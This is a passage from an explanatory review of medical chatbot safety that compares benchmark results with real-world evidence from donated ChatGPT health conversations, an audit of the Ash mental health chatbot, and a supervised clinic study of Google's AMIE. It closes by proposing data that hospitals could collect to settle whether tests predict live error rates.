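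The direction of the change is convincing, but its size is less certain. Under the new instructions, the judge had to look for vulnerabilities and could take off a point for a highly vulnerable user. Its separate scores for likelihood, severity and warnings also moved towards more risk, which suggests that the extra rule does not fully explain the change. But the same judge gave those scores after reading the same profile, and no clinician checked them. ChatGPT may also not have had access to the earlier conversations when it replied, so the result is a better measure of the risk to users than of how often ChatGPT ignored information it had.

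### Did newer models make the advice safer?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also compared the versions of ChatGPT that had answered. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The table leaves out GPT-4o and GPT-5, which came in between and had nearly identical rates.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
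| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as safer only in India and Nigeria, but its rate was below GPT-5.1's in all four countries. The GPT-5.2 figures are unstable because some countries had as few as 30 conversations with that model.

These results do not establish that the newer models gave worse advice on the same questions. An automated judge assigned every score, and the people who donated their histories were paid volunteers from a crowdwork site, not a random sample of users. People may also have trusted newer models with harder questions. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for topic and country, but questions within a topic can vary in severity, from a mild cold to chest pain. The pattern also appeared among 240 users who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. The judge rated 19.0% of their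 GPT-5 conversations as high-risk, compared with 27.8% of their GPT-5.1 conversations. A change in who was using ChatGPT therefore cannot fully explain the pattern, though these users may have changed what they asked.

Longer conversations could also explain part of the increase, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply. If each reply had a 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with ten replies would have a 40% chance of containing an unsafe one, compared with 23% for five replies. The researchers suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer, but they do not report adjusting for length. It would be fairer to give old and new models the same questions and have clinicians grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

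The researchers claim only that risk did not decline. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported a much lower rate of medical hallucinations than for GPT-4o. However, the share of donated conversations that were high-risk was almost the same for both models. Both results may be correct, because a model can make fewer false statements and still fail to send people to a doctor. But a hospital that expected a similar fall in unsafe advice would probably have been disappointed.

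### An audit of a mental health chatbot

Services built for one purpose have reported much better results. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. On a published set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash produced potentially harmful content in 6.2% of replies, compared with 18% to 52% for six general models. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two other published tests, so those tests no longer help in choosing a model.

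The researchers then audited 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. An automated judge looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and confirmed a risk in 80 of them. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, and the three in which it failed to do so all involved self-harm.

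The paper reports 3 failures in the 800 conversations the judge flagged, or 0.38%. Those 800 include false alarms and conversations the classifier caught. For an at-risk user the classifier missed, the more relevant rate is 3 in 80, or 3.75%.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for failures that the judge had missed. Six showed a risk, and the chatbot had offered help in all six. The researchers correctly conclude that such failures affect at most 0.5% of all conversations, but this figure is low mostly because few conversations involve a risk. With no failures in only six cases, the true failure rate among users at risk could still be as high as 39%.

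Some of the language the clinicians read would be hard to anticipate when writing a test. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier missed later messages that used only this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help. One of the three failures involved the ambiguous abbreviation "SH". Reading real conversations is the best way to find such language, which a hospital can then add to its tests.

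The audit does not show whether the earlier tests predicted Ash's performance. Those tests ran the model without its classifier and mostly looked for harmful content, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources. The audit also covered only suicide and self-harm, and did not examine whether Ash's other statements were supported or up to date.

### A hundred clinic patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's research system AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for any of the study's four reasons: immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, advice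 that could cause clinical harm, or a request from the patient.

In this case, earlier tests seem to have predicted the outcome fairly well. In simulations with actors, AMIE had performed about as well as primary care doctors. In the clinic, reviewers compared diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the doctors without knowing who had written each one. They found no significant difference in diagnostic quality or safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who then saw the doctor.

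AMIE's design may explain the contrast with the British trial. It leads the interview, then gives a summary for the patient to correct, so less depends on the patient's first message. The patients also saw a doctor afterwards and did not have to choose a diagnosis by themselves. But they were a selected group, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or had no computer.

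There were no stops in 100 conversations, so by the 3/n rule the upper limit on the true rate of stops is about 3%. The table shows how easily a study of this size could miss a less common problem.

| True share of conversations that need stopping | Chance of seeing none in 100 | Expected number in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 5,000 |
| 3% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 100 |

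The result makes a rate of 5% very unlikely for patients like these, but it is weak evidence against a rate of 1% and almost no evidence against 0.1%. The researchers also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations. Analyzing the two models separately gives an upper limit of about 6% on the rate for each.

The supervising physicians stopped no conversations, but they spoke up in three: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once after AMIE told a patient that a past operation was still to come. That claim was false, and nothing in the patient's history could have supported it. The paper gives no cause, but the model may have misjudged the current date, because its knowledge ended in January 2025 and the study began that April. The same mistake could be serious for someone who needs to know how many days remain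 before surgery.

The rate was 3% (three of 100 conversations), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Because a physician was there to correct mistakes, the study cannot show what these patients would have done without one. It supports using AMIE under supervision, but provides much less evidence about an assistant that answers patients at night without supervision.

### Data that would settle the question

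To learn whether tests predict live performance, researchers need test results and live results for the same version of each service. Data from one service could reveal a gap between the two, but researchers would have to compare several services to learn whether those with better test scores are safer in use. Perhaps 20 releases from different hospitals and companies would be enough to see a strong relationship. For each release, clinicians could grade about 750 randomly chosen live conversations, enough to estimate an unsafe rate of 2% to within one percentage point. They should grade the test answers by the same rules, without knowing which answers came from the test.

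The shared records would need to include the conversation, the details that a MedLog record holds, and the relevant parts of the patient's record. Reviewers could then judge separately whether each answer was unsupported, stale or unsafe. A call a week later could establish what the patient understood and did, which a transcript doesn't show.

Some of this work could start now. The donated ChatGPT histories are dated and cover more than three years, so the researchers could look for questions about guidance that changed in that time and count how often ChatGPT kept giving the old advice. Outsiders cannot do the same with Ash because its transcripts are not public. Hospitals will have similar privacy concerns, but they could grade their own conversations, publish the labels and test scores, and let outside clinicians check a sample on site.

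If releases with better test scores almost always had lower error rates with real patients, a hospital could choose a service by its scores and use monitoring mainly to catch changes. The tests might well predict unsafe answers but not stale ones, since no test can include guidance that nobody has written yet. Hospitals would then have to keep monitoring for stale answers, however good the scores were. If the tests predicted neither, a hospital would have to treat its launch as a trial, starting with a few hundred patients and having a clinician read every answer. Until there are data comparing test scores with live error rates, such a trial is the safer way to introduce an assistant that answers questions about medicines.
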